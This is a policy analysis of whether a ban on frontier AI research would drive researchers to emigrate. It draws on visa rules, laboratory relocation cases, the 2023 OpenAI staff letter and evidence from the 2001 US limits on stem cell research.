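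A ban on frontier AI would mainly affect researchers who are already settled, and it would outlaw their current work. The federal investigations are the closest comparison, because they made ordinary research riskier for scientists with established careers, some of whom lost their jobs as a result. But the research stayed legal, and scientists could reduce the risk by giving up a grant or a Chinese collaborator without changing topic. Frontier researchers under a ban would not have that option, so the low departure rates after 2018 probably understate how many would leave.

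### American visa rules for AI researchers now

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B applications for workers outside the United States. Official guidance the following month exempted people already in the country who were switching from another visa, such as foreign students who had just finished a degree. Employers and universities challenged the payment in court. Stan reported in late September 2026 that the administration had since proposed a fee of $103,265 on new H-1B visas, which would have no legal force until the government issued a final regulation.

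Over a three-year visa, a flat $100,000 fee equals about 3% of pay for a researcher earning $1 million a year and almost half for a university researcher earning $70,000. The fee is therefore more likely to keep out people at the start of their careers than the senior staff whom frontier laboratories compete for.

The best-known researchers also have alternatives to the H-1B. The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability in science or business, has no annual cap or lottery. Applicants need evidence such as major awards, influential publications or high pay, which many authors at leading AI conferences can provide. The EB-1A category offers permanent residence to people with similar records, who can apply without an employer. But US law limits how many of these places go to people born in any one country, so applicants from China and India can wait years.

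A researcher with a strong publication record can probably use these routes to get into several rich countries, so if they stay after a ban, immigration rules are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Recruitment by other countries

China introduced the K visa for young scientists in October 2025. Applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The Straits Times reports that China has also offered foreign researchers lucrative grants over the past two years. Nobody has published a figure for how many AI researchers the visa has attracted. The Carnegie count cannot be used to measure this, because researchers submitted their papers for the December 2025 conference in May, before the visa existed.

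Several other governments tried to recruit scientists from the United States in 2025:

- **Britain** announced a £54 million fund to bring in 60 to 80 researchers. Its Global Talent visa already admitted leading scientists without a job offer.
- **The European Union** promised €500 million for 2025 to 2027 under the name Choose Europe.
- **Canada** announced C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers over several years.

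These programmes cover all of science. The British fund works out at between £675,000 and £900,000 per person, which could support a university researcher and a small team for a few years but would not pay for enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Canada provides one of the few measures of demand. In July 2023 it offered work permits to people who held H-1B visas in the United States, and received the maximum of 10,000 applications within two days. This shows that many skilled immigrants wanted an alternative, at least as insurance. But applying takes little effort, and someone with a Canadian permit can still stay in California. The applicants also came from every occupation, so we can't tell how many worked on AI.

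### Limits on leaving

A government could try to keep research from moving abroad by stopping researchers from leaving. China's exit and entry law lets officials stop citizens who might endanger national security or interests from going abroad. The law does not mention AI, and the evidence that China limits travel by AI staff comes mostly from newspaper reports with unnamed sources.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. This was advice, not a formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets or that the US might detain them. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. A year later, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese government had stopped two founders of Manus from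 leaving China while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. Manus, which makes AI agents, had moved from China to Singapore.

The three reports describe different measures by different organisations, and independent reporters reached similar conclusions. Some prominent people in Chinese AI probably cannot travel freely. It is unknown how many people this affects, or whether the limits cover ordinary researchers or only those with valuable secrets.

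Travel limits probably explain little of the rise in China's retention rate, because most of it happened before 2022, several years before these reports. Chinese companies also have other ways to keep people. Stan notes that AI and chip companies have been giving engineers shares, which are worth more to those who stay.

The limits could still affect research flight to China. A Chinese citizen in California who is considering a job in Hangzhou has to think about whether they could leave again. If Chinese laboratories hold the passports of staff who know important secrets, they would probably hold the passport of a researcher from a rival frontier laboratory. Some people who would otherwise accept a two-year job in China may refuse it if they could not safely quit.

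The United States generally lets its citizens take jobs abroad, but it can restrict the work they do there. In October 2022 the Commerce Department required US citizens and permanent residents, including those living in China, to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Under a similar rule for frontier AI, an American who moved abroad would have to give up the work or break US law. The rule would be much less of a constraint on a foreign citizen who gave up US residence and did not plan to return.

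### How long the effects take to reach author counts

How quickly a new rule affects the counts of conference authors depends on whom it affects. An established researcher who moves abroad will usually list the new employer on their next paper, so the move can show up in the counts within a year or two.

A hiring rule takes longer to show up in conference data. Most new H-1B workers at private companies apply in the spring and start in October, so the payment introduced in September 2025 had its first full effect on people starting in October 2026. They could submit papers to NeurIPS in May 2027 and attend the conference that December. If analysts take nine months to process the data, as they did for the 2025 conference, the results will come out in about September 2028, three years after the rule.

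The effects of rules about students take even longer to appear. Someone kept out of an American doctorate by the May 2020 proclamation would probably have started one elsewhere in 2020 or 2021 and published a first major paper two or three years later. The 2025 count can include that person as a student in Britain or China, but it cannot show where they will take their first job.

If a ban on frontier work drove established researchers abroad, their moves could appear in the counts sooner than the effects of most visa rules, but only if they kept publishing. People who join frontier laboratories often stop publishing.

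## Where companies put their laboratories and whether staff followed

Where researchers work depends on where employers put jobs, as well as on visa rules. In the best-documented cases, companies opened AI laboratories in cities where the researchers they wanted already lived, and those researchers changed employer much more often than they changed country. Most of the evidence about companies asking staff to emigrate comes from China. In Europe and California, companies have warned that AI rules would drive them or their engineers away, but no large-scale departure followed.

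### DeepMind in London

Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when most people thought such a company belonged in Silicon Valley. Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* reported that DeepMind would stay in London, and Hassabis later said, in remarks published by Business Insider, that he had insisted on staying there.

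In *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, Ahmed (2026) quotes Hassabis's main reason for basing DeepMind in London: "I knew there was the talent here." Hassabis says American companies were overlooking these people, and he expected no competition for them for four or five years. This is a founder's account, given long afterwards, and he also mentions national pride and a liking for being the underdog. Still, Google left the laboratory in London for 12 years when it could have moved it at any time, perhaps because it expected to lose staff in a move.

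Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, after model delays and several prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's technology chief, now runs the laboratory from California. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he had moved there within the past year and that oversight of Gemini, Google's main AI model, moved with him. *London's DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026), a republished Bloomberg column, warns that a company's other high-value jobs often end up near its top executives. That could draw researchers to California over several years, but Google did not announce a transfer of its London staff, whose number Hassabis had put in the thousands in April.

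Control of a frontier project therefore moved from one country to another, but very few people moved with it. If Britain banned frontier work, Google could continue the work using staff it already has in California. The project would have left Britain, but the number of researchers emigrating might be close to zero.

### Meta's Paris laboratory and Mistral

Meta, then called Facebook, opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015, its first outside the United States. Facebook (2015) said it chose the city because France had some of the world's best researchers, and it signed an agreement with Inria, the French computer science institute, to train doctoral students jointly.

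Asterès' *Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025) followed what became of the laboratory's people. Asterès, a French consultancy, looked up 123 current and former members on LinkedIn. Leaving out 22 students who were still working on doctorates, it found:

| | Researchers and engineers | Students who finished doctorates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still at Meta | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Now work elsewhere | 9 | 26 | 35 |

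About 35% of these 101 people had left Meta, but only 7% worked outside France. Among those who left, 10% had gone abroad, which is only three or four people. The study's summary slightly overstates how many of those who left the laboratory were still in Paris. It gives 93%, but that figure includes people who never left Meta.

Meta paid for the study and had an interest in showing that its laboratory benefits France. The figure is low partly because many of the students graduated recently, since about ten now finish each year. People who accept a job or a doctorate in Paris also probably like living there. Still, the people who left the laboratory had skills that American companies wanted, and nearly all found work without emigrating. Nine were at Mistral, a French AI company, six at Google DeepMind's Paris office, and three at Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory.

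Mistral shows how a foreign company's branch can supply the staff for a domestic competitor. Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, founded it in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at Meta's Paris laboratory. All three are French. Fortune (2025) reports that they raised more than a billion euros within a year. Meta's research division had released the first of its Llama language models only two months before Mistral began. By May 2025, 11 of the 14 authors of the Llama paper had left Meta, according to Johnivan (2025), in *Will Meta’s Retention Issues Put Its Llama AI in Jeopardy?*

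Some experienced people in France learned the methods of American laboratories without living in America. If the United States banned frontier work, France would therefore be a more plausible destination than its share of conference authors suggests, though Mistral has had far less money and computing power than the leading American companies.

Mistral soon sought to hire researchers in California. Contrary Research (2024), the research arm of an investment firm, reported that 20 of Mistral's 100 employees were already in the San Francisco Bay Area when the company decided to open an office there. Many had joined within the previous six months, so they were probably local hires rather than staff who had moved from Paris. One founder was reportedly considering moving there.

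### Zurich offices and a team of three

Three computer vision researchers in Zurich have persuaded two companies in turn to hire them as a group. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai worked together at Google DeepMind's office in the city, and OpenAI hired all three in December 2024. They were to lead OpenAI's new Zurich office, according to Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich*. The office would first work on systems that combine text, images and sound, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work*.

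Less than seven months later, Meta hired the same three people (Reuters, *Meta hires three OpenAI researchers, WSJ reports*, 2025). OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers* notes that Meta had offered some researchers $100 million, although Beyer publicly denied that the three had received signing bonuses of that size.

To hire these researchers, OpenAI opened an office where they lived instead of requiring them to move to San Francisco. Other companies have also gone to Zurich for its researchers. Anthropic chose the city in November 2024. Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, calling it "a natural home" for Anthropic's European growth. The Financial Times reported that Apple had recruited AI specialists from Google for a laboratory there.

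Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to businesses, attributes the region's success to good universities, stable regulation and quality of life, though it has an interest in saying so. More usefully, it also describes how people move between institutions, with Google engineers teaching at ETH Zurich, the technical university, and ETH graduates joining companies such as Anthropic. Each employer trains people whom others can hire, so it eventually makes little sense to ask whether the laboratories or the researchers came first.

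The Zurich case suggests that a ban in one country might move people only a short distance, since a small group that can get a company to open an office in its own city could probably get one in a neighbouring country where the work was legal. But the three researchers did not have to build a frontier laboratory, because OpenAI already had the computers, the money and hundreds of colleagues in San Francisco. A team that fled an American ban would have to find all of these elsewhere.

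### Microsoft's offers to staff in China

Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where Kaiming He worked on ResNet, trained many of the people who now lead Chinese AI. In June 2023 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory was applying for visas to move some of its best AI researchers to Vancouver. The report put the number at 20 to 40, although a person close to Microsoft said fewer would go that year (JW Insights, *Microsoft plans to move top AI experts from China to Canada*).

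Microsoft disputed the story. It said the Vancouver laboratory would take staff from around the world, including China (TechNode, 2023), and denied that the Beijing laboratory was leaving (Pandaily, *Microsoft Research Asia Refutes Rumors of Relocating from China to Canada*, 2023). The two accounts can both be right, since a company can transfer 30 people without closing a laboratory of 200. Fudzilla later relayed a report that US officials had questioned whether Microsoft could keep the Beijing laboratory, and that Vancouver was partly a backup in case more researchers needed to move. The choice of Vancouver is not surprising, since Glennon found that American companies often hire in Canada when they cannot bring workers to the United States.

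Microsoft made a larger offer in May 2024, when it asked 700 to 800 employees in China to consider moving to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia, according to The Wall Street Journal. Semafor's *Microsoft’s offer to relocate China workers could hit Beijing’s AI ambitions* describes most of them as Chinese engineers in cloud computing. A source told Feng and Pan (2024) that employees had until 7 June to decide and that anyone who declined could stay with the China team. *Relocation of Microsoft’s Chinese AI Team Won’t Impact Related Operations in China* (Lu, 2024) gives a much lower number, citing an insider who said that about 100 people had received the relocation email.

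| | Vancouver plan, 2023 | Relocation offer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | AI researchers in Beijing | Mostly cloud computing and AI engineers |
| Number asked | 20 to 40, or fewer | 700 to 800, or about 100 |
| Destination | Canada | United States, Ireland, Australia and others |
| Number who moved | Not published | Not published |

Microsoft's offer is close to an experiment on willingness to emigrate, but the acceptance figures are missing. The company named a date, promised a job, and would presumably have handled the visas. An acceptance count of, say, 300 out of 800 would be much better evidence than a survey answer. However, employees who declined could keep working in China, so the acceptance rate would probably be lower than under a ban that ended their jobs.

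In June 2026 Microsoft told cloud computing employees in Beijing and Shanghai that their jobs would end on 6 July, according to Jungco (2026), in *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Hundreds of Azure Jobs in China*. The company reportedly cut 200 to 400 jobs because of tighter American and Chinese rules on data. TrendForce (2026), in *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Up to 400 Azure Jobs in China*, counts this as at least the third round of cuts there in two years. Microsoft therefore did not move all of its affected staff when governments made their work harder to do in China. It is unknown how many of those who lost their jobs had turned down a transfer in 2024.

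Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore, is a rare example of who goes when a whole company leaves. Chinese media reported in July 2025 that it had about 120 employees in China and was moving roughly 40 core technical staff and dismissing most of the others. Commentators linked the move to US limits on investment in Chinese AI. The company chose whom to take, so these figures don't show what share of staff were willing to move, but a few dozen experienced people were apparently prepared to emigrate together within months. Singapore is also an easy destination for Chinese engineers, many of whom would find the language and food familiar.

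### The threat by OpenAI's staff in 2023

Researchers are much more valuable abroad if they go as a team, and each may be unwilling to go without the others. The best-known example of AI staff organising to leave together is at OpenAI in San Francisco. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later Microsoft announced that Altman would lead a new AI team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join him unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman was back at OpenAI within five days, and the mass move never took place.

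An open letter works because each person's decision depends on other people's. For example, a team of 100 might include ten people who would leave whatever happened, 30 who would leave if at least ten others did, and 40 who would leave if at least 40 others did. If they can all see who has signed, the first group brings in the second, the two together bring in the third, and 80 people leave. If only eight people would leave whatever happened, only those eight leave.

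So a small difference in the number of determined people can decide whether a laboratory loses a handful of staff or most of them. A survey average would not show which was about to happen. The low yearly departure rates in career studies may also mislead here, because most of the people studied decided one at a time.

But the OpenAI letter is poor evidence that the signatories would have emigrated. Microsoft was offering work in the same city, reportedly in the offices of its subsidiary LinkedIn, so no family would have had to move. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, so the team could have resumed its work quickly. Under a US ban, no employer in San Francisco could make such an offer, and a foreign employer would have no legal right to OpenAI's models.

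The signatories also wanted to reverse a decision, and a threat can help do that even if the people making it would rather not carry it out. Some employees later told reporters that they had never wanted to work for Microsoft. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale at risk.

Meta's recruitment of OpenAI staff was not unusual. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher on language models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) describes an analysis by Zeki Data, which found that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining engineering talent while Google DeepMind was losing it. Loyalty to an employer is therefore unlikely to keep researchers in a country.

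### Threats to leave over AI rules

In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the law in 2024, and by December of that year OpenAI had offices in the EU cities of Brussels, Dublin and Paris, and in London, according to Keystone-SDA's *Technology Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024).

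The threat may not have been empty. Altman was objecting to a draft that might have put systems like ChatGPT in the law's high-risk category, and the final version gave general-purpose models separate and mostly lighter duties. OpenAI had lobbied for changes of this kind, so it may have stayed because it got much of what it wanted. It also had no office in the EU when Altman spoke, so he was threatening to withdraw a product, not to move researchers. The offices it opened later do not show much about research, since a company needs sales, legal and policy staff wherever it has customers.

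Meta also treated products and research differently. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next image-capable Llama models in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. It kept its Paris laboratory open, and researchers there could still develop models that Meta would not release in the EU.

California had a similar argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a state bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced it, replied that moving its headquarters would not exempt a company, because the bill covered any company doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither claim was tested.

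Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Seven months after the law took effect, Google was concentrating its AI leadership in California. Other considerations mattered much more to that choice than a disclosure law, but the law clearly did not deter Google.

These episodes justify some scepticism the next time a company says that a rule will drive researchers away. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of a ban, because the rules worked differently. The AI Act and SB 1047 both applied to companies that served the local market, even if their researchers were elsewhere. Moving a laboratory from Paris to Zurich would not have exempted its models from European law, so companies had little reason to move. A ban on frontier research would apply where the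 research takes place, so researchers could avoid it by crossing the border unless the government also restricted its citizens' work abroad. Companies would also have far more to lose, since publishing a safety plan costs a frontier developer very little and stopping work could cost it most of its value.

### Headquarters, staff and computers in different countries

Cases like these reach the public because a company announces an office or a journalist learns about a dispute. Openings are good publicity for the company and the politicians who attend, but companies seldom announce that they rejected a city, or that they offered 50 people a transfer and 45 refused. The known cases therefore probably make laboratories look more mobile than they are, though they also miss quiet transfers of a few people between existing offices.

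A headquarters address is a particularly unreliable guide to where researchers live. AMI Labs, which AI pioneer Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta in late 2025, is officially a Paris company. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that President Emmanuel Macron publicly welcomed the choice of Paris, but LeCun still lives in New York and teaches at New York University.

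| Company | Headquarters or head of AI work | Staff elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Paris | LeCun in New York, with offices planned there and in Montreal and Singapore |
| Mistral, November 2024 | Paris | 20 of 100 employees in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| Google DeepMind, August 2026 | California | Thousands of researchers in London |

The computers can be in a different country from the researcher. A researcher in Zurich can start a training run on chips in Texas for a company in San Francisco. A Swiss ban on frontier research would stop that person's work but would not affect the chips or most of the team. An American ban could shut down the chips even if no one in Zurich had broken a local law. The researcher would then need a new supplier of computing power but would not need to move.

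## Embryonic stem cell scientists after the 2001 US funding limits

In August 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Afterward, stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical scientists to say they expected to leave their institutions, and they received more job offers from abroad. But publication records show only a brief and uncertain rise in moves to other countries. Moves to California rose more clearly after the state promised $3 billion for stem cell research.

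### What the policy restricted

Human embryonic stem cells come from embryos about five days old and can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists grow them as cell lines, which are populations that keep dividing in the laboratory. Starting a new line usually destroys the embryo, which is why many people object to the research. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on lines that already existed. Research on newer lines stayed legal under federal law, and scientists could pay for it with private or state money (Furman, Murray and Stern, *Growing Stem Cells*, 2012).

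The limits still mattered, because the federal government pays for most basic biomedical research at American universities. Scientists with federal grants who wanted to study newer lines had to set up a physically separate laboratory. Bush had said more than 60 lines would qualify, but only 21 had approval five years later (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which made it harder to turn discoveries into treatments. The limits lasted until March 2009.

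Some states, including Louisiana and South Dakota, went further and restricted research on embryos regardless of who paid for it. California voters instead approved Proposition 71 in November 2004, which authorized $3 billion for stem cell research over ten years. That is about $300 million a year, more than ten times what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005. Lawsuits delayed the money, and the state did not award its first grants, worth $12.1 million, until April 2006.

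### What stem cell scientists expected to do

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes in September and October 2005. In January 2006 he asked biomedical scientists who did not use stem cells similar questions. Respondents rated their chance of leaving their institution within three to four years on a ten-point scale, and Levine counted a rating of six or more as "likely".

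| | Stem cell scientists | Other biomedical scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,033 | 3,751 |
| Usable answers | 365 (35%) | 1,029 (27%) |
| Laboratory heads likely to leave | 34% | 21% |
| Students and postdocs likely to leave | 73% | 79% |
| Students and postdocs who would prefer to go abroad if they moved | 21% | 7% |

The 34% includes people who expected to move to another American university, so it does not measure willingness to emigrate. Students and postdocs were more mobile in both groups because their posts were temporary. Levine attributes the difference in their interest in going abroad to the larger share of foreign scientists in stem cell research.

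Stem cell research was also new and fashionable, which might have made its scientists more mobile under any policy. To separate the two explanations, Levine compared laboratory heads in states that restricted embryo research or cloning with those elsewhere. Stem cell scientists' ratings were 1.1 points higher in restrictive states, beyond any difference among other biomedical scientists. This suggests that policy mattered, but only about 44 of the stem cell laboratory heads worked in restrictive states. Levine's model, which also included age, tenure and birthplace, explained only about 15% of the variation in answers.

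Levine also asked what would influence a decision to move. Laboratory heads and junior colleagues both rated the strength of the collaborator network and the quality of the facilities highest. Asked for the single most important factor, 37% of laboratory heads chose collaborators and 15% chose state funding for stem cell research. Among students and postdocs, 35% chose the availability of tenure.

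Yet money seemed to matter much more when Levine described a specific offer. New Jersey was considering spending $380 million on stem cell buildings and grants. Among scientists from other states, 11% were strongly interested in working there without the programme, and 65% if it went ahead. Perhaps asking about one programme makes people think about the money and forget everything else they would weigh. If so, a survey about a single foreign offer could exaggerate AI researchers' interest too.

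California was among the top three states chosen by 89% of scientists who used human embryonic stem cells or expected to, compared with 47% of other biomedical scientists. Levine (2007), in *State Stem Cell Policies and the Geographic Preferences*, still found a gap of 33 percentage points after excluding preferences for the state where people already lived. States that explicitly supported the research made up 66% of stem cell scientists' choices and 32% of the other group's.

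### Job offers and foreign destinations

The same surveys covered job offers in the previous 12 months, and Levine published the results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Heads of stem cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have received any offer and 5.3 times as likely to have received one from abroad, according to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). An estimated 12%, or about 25 respondents, had offers from both home and abroad.

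A reader of California Stem Cell Report objected that scientists in trendy fields naturally get more offers. That could explain the number of offers better than it explains their location, since 34% of offers to stem cell scientists were for jobs in California, compared with 11% of offers to other scientists. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* notes that people can turn offers down, and that Levine thought there were too few foreign offers to draw firm conclusions.

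Levine later studied foreign destinations in *Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* (2010). Countries with permissive policies were more popular with stem cell scientists. China appealed to American scientists from many biomedical fields, nearly all of them members of the Chinese diaspora, while Singapore appealed more specifically to stem cell scientists.

China's limited appeal matches the pattern in AI, where hardly any of the elite researchers who work in China earned their first degree elsewhere. Singapore is more relevant to research flight, because scientists without family ties there were apparently attracted by the work it allowed. It also had money to spend on them. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers* reports that Edward Holmes, dean of the medical school at the University of California, San Diego, and his wife, Judith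 Swain, also a senior figure at the school, took research posts in Singapore. Two government biologists who chose Singapore over Stanford told AP that they would face fewer restrictions in Singapore.

The most famous departure was that of Roger Pedersen, a stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, who decided to leave for Britain before Bush announced the policy. He said that political uncertainty threatened his research. A comparison that starts on the day a rule takes effect would miss people like him. A long public debate about banning frontier AI might likewise lead some researchers to leave before any ban, including from countries that never adopt one.

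### Where they went

Publication records can be used to check whether such cases were typical. MEDLINE, a catalogue of biomedical papers, lists authors' institutions, so a change of city between papers usually means an author has moved. In 2021 two analysts used MEDLINE to trace scientists' moves between 1998 and 2008. For each year, they compared the cities on an author's papers from the two years before with those from the two years after. They used software to distinguish authors with the same name.

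The analysts searched titles and abstracts to sort scientists into four groups:

- Human embryonic stem cell researchers, whom the policy affected directly.
- Researchers who worked on embryonic stem cells but not on human embryos.
- Researchers who worked on other stem cells.
- Life scientists with no link to stem cell research.

If the policy drove people abroad, moves abroad should have risen only in the first group. Papers appear long after the work begins, so the analysts counted someone as a human embryonic stem cell researcher from three years before their first paper on the subject.

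The table below shows the analysts' estimates converted into odds, which are the share of movers who chose a destination divided by the share who did not. It compares human embryonic stem cell researchers who moved with life scientists who moved but had no link to stem cells. A figure of 1 means the two groups had the same odds.

| Year | Relative odds of going abroad | Relative odds of choosing California |
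|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2000 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2001 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2002 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2003 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 2004 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 2005 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 2006 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2007 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2008 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Moves abroad rose in 2003 and returned to normal the following year. The rise was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It was significant when the comparison group was other stem cell researchers, but so was a larger difference in the opposite direction in 1999, two years before the policy. With ten yearly estimates, one or two will often look unusual by chance.

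Even if the 2003 rise was real, it was small. If 220 of every 1,000 human embryonic stem cell researchers changed city, about the average in the data, and a fifth of those movers would normally have gone abroad, that is 44 people. With odds 1.4 times as high, it would be about 58. The one-fifth share is invented, but any plausible share gives a similar result, an extra loss of one or two researchers in every hundred.

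The evidence for moves to California is stronger. Among human embryonic stem cell researchers outside California who moved, the share who chose California rose from 5% in 2003 to 12% in 2006, then fell to about 7%, the usual level for life scientists. Those already in California also became less likely to leave. Much of the rise came before the state had paid out much money, so researchers were probably responding to the promise of funding and to universities hiring in expectation of it.

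Proposition 71 may not fully explain the increase after 2004. Critics quoted in Capitol Weekly's *Study sees stem cell gold rush* said California would probably have led in stem cell jobs anyway. The table gives this some support, since stem cell researchers who moved in 2000 and 2001 also favoured California. The increase may therefore have been partly a return to an earlier pattern that the federal limits had interrupted.

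### Why plans and moves differed

The preferences Levine's respondents gave in late 2005 were a much better guide to where scientists would move than to how many would go. California was a top-three choice for 89% of respondents, and over the next year an unusually large share of those who moved went there. But even in the peak year, only 12% of movers chose it. AI researchers who estimated their own chance of leaving the United States seem to have exaggerated it too.

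Part of the gap arises because Levine asked where people would work if they could choose any state, whereas a real move requires a job there and a willing family. *Multiscale impact of researcher mobility* cites a large study in which scientists were less likely to relocate if they had recently won a competitive grant or had children in high school. Successful laboratory heads in their forties, whose departure would matter most, often have both.

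Many scientists also continued their research without moving. Universities such as Harvard raised private money, and Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly matched public funding in the years after the policy. Others worked with partners in countries with looser rules. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) found in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* that almost 30% of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author. American scientists worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones. The ratio was 1.5 in other stem cell research and in RNA interference, a way of switching off genes.

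American research in the field declined at first but then recovered. Furman and colleagues counted papers that built on the main discoveries made before the policy, and compared them with papers that built on early work in RNA interference, an unrestricted field that arose at the same time. American output was 35% to 40% lower than expected, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. It recovered almost completely at top universities but not at less prestigious ones, perhaps because famous institutions could find donors more easily.

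According to Vakili and colleagues, by 2010 the United States had produced 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells, the same as its share in RNA interference. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, found that the American share rose from 22% in 1998 to 2001 to 31% in 2006 to 2008. The policy reduced American work on creating new cell lines, the activity it most directly targeted, but this was less than a tenth of the field.

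The surveys and the publication records also miss different people. Levine surveyed scientists who were still in the United States in 2005, which excluded anyone who had emigrated in the first four years. The publication study identified researchers by their papers on human embryos, so it would have missed a graduate student who planned to enter the field in 2001 but chose heart disease instead. It also would not have counted the move of someone who emigrated and stopped publishing. We therefore know more about whether people left than about how many stayed and changed topic.

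### How well the comparison fits AI

A national ban on frontier AI would probably make a larger share of researchers want to leave than the stem cell limits did, because it would rule out most of the ways stem cell scientists continued their work at home. But researchers who left would also find it harder to resume their work abroad than stem cell scientists did.

**A funding limit is much weaker than a ban.** Stem cell scientists who lost federal support could look for a donor, but a ban would make it illegal for AI researchers to continue, whoever funded them. A federal funding limit alone would barely affect frontier AI laboratories, because companies and investors pay for them.

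Countries that restricted the research itself offer a closer parallel. Vakili and colleagues counted ten, including Germany, Italy and Japan. Between 1999 and 2010, these countries produced 28% of the world's papers on other stem cells but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The restrictions seem to have greatly reduced embryonic stem cell research there, but nobody tracked what happened to the scientists. The shortfall was roughly 300 papers, compared with about 18,000 that these countries published on other stem cells, so the scientists who would have written the missing papers could have emigrated or switched to other cells without visibly changing the larger total.

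*Policy driven changes in animal research practices* reports on a Dutch survey about replacing animal experiments. Most respondents said they would consider moving to another institute, state or country if their research were no longer allowed where they worked. Levine's results suggest discounting such answers heavily.

**Stem cell scientists could move to a permissive state without leaving the US.** Moving from Michigan to California requires no visa, and a partner can look for work in the same language. In 2005 and 2006, the share of movers going abroad was below normal and the share going to California was above normal, so California may have attracted people who would otherwise have emigrated. Levine expected state programmes to have this effect.

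Under a federal ban on frontier AI, researchers could not legally continue their work by moving to another state. Some who would have been willing to move within the country would have to emigrate or change topic. The stem cell case is a better guide to what would happen if only California or a single European Union country restricted frontier work, since EU citizens can work in any other member country. I would then expect moves over short distances to be much more common than moves over long ones.

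About 80% of the human embryonic stem cell researchers in the publication study worked at universities and fewer than 3% at companies. A tenured professor who loses a line of research keeps a salary and can start another project, whereas an AI engineer whose company closes its frontier programme may lose their job and so has more reason to look abroad. Companies can also hire much faster than universities.

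On the other hand, academic scientists can move their work more easily. Their methods are mostly in published papers, and a professor can often take a project to a new university, whereas frontier AI staff would have to leave their employer's code, data and trained models behind.

**Stem cell research does not need huge computing sites.** Several American universities received private pledges of more than $10 million each, enough to pay for a serious stem cell programme but far too little to train a frontier model. Vakili and colleagues list 34 countries with flexible stem cell policies, from Belgium to Singapore, and a scientist could do useful work in many of them, but only a handful of countries could support a frontier AI team. Singapore could attract American biologists with money, good laboratories and looser rules, but an AI team would also need a very large supply of chips.

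The need for chips also makes a ban on AI research easier to enforce. A government can look for data centres that use as much electricity as a town, but it cannot easily find every incubator used to grow cells. Smaller AI experiments are much harder to detect, and researchers could run them in many more countries.

**Moral objection came mostly from outside stem cell research.** Furman and colleagues argue that scientists are most likely to find ways round a funding restriction when the work is exciting, other money is available and they reject the policy's rationale. Stem cell research was exciting and had other funding, and Furman and colleagues describe its scientists as largely disagreeing with the reasons for the policy. People who believed that destroying embryos was wrong had presumably chosen other work already, so Levine's survey and the publication records offer little evidence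 of how objectors behave.

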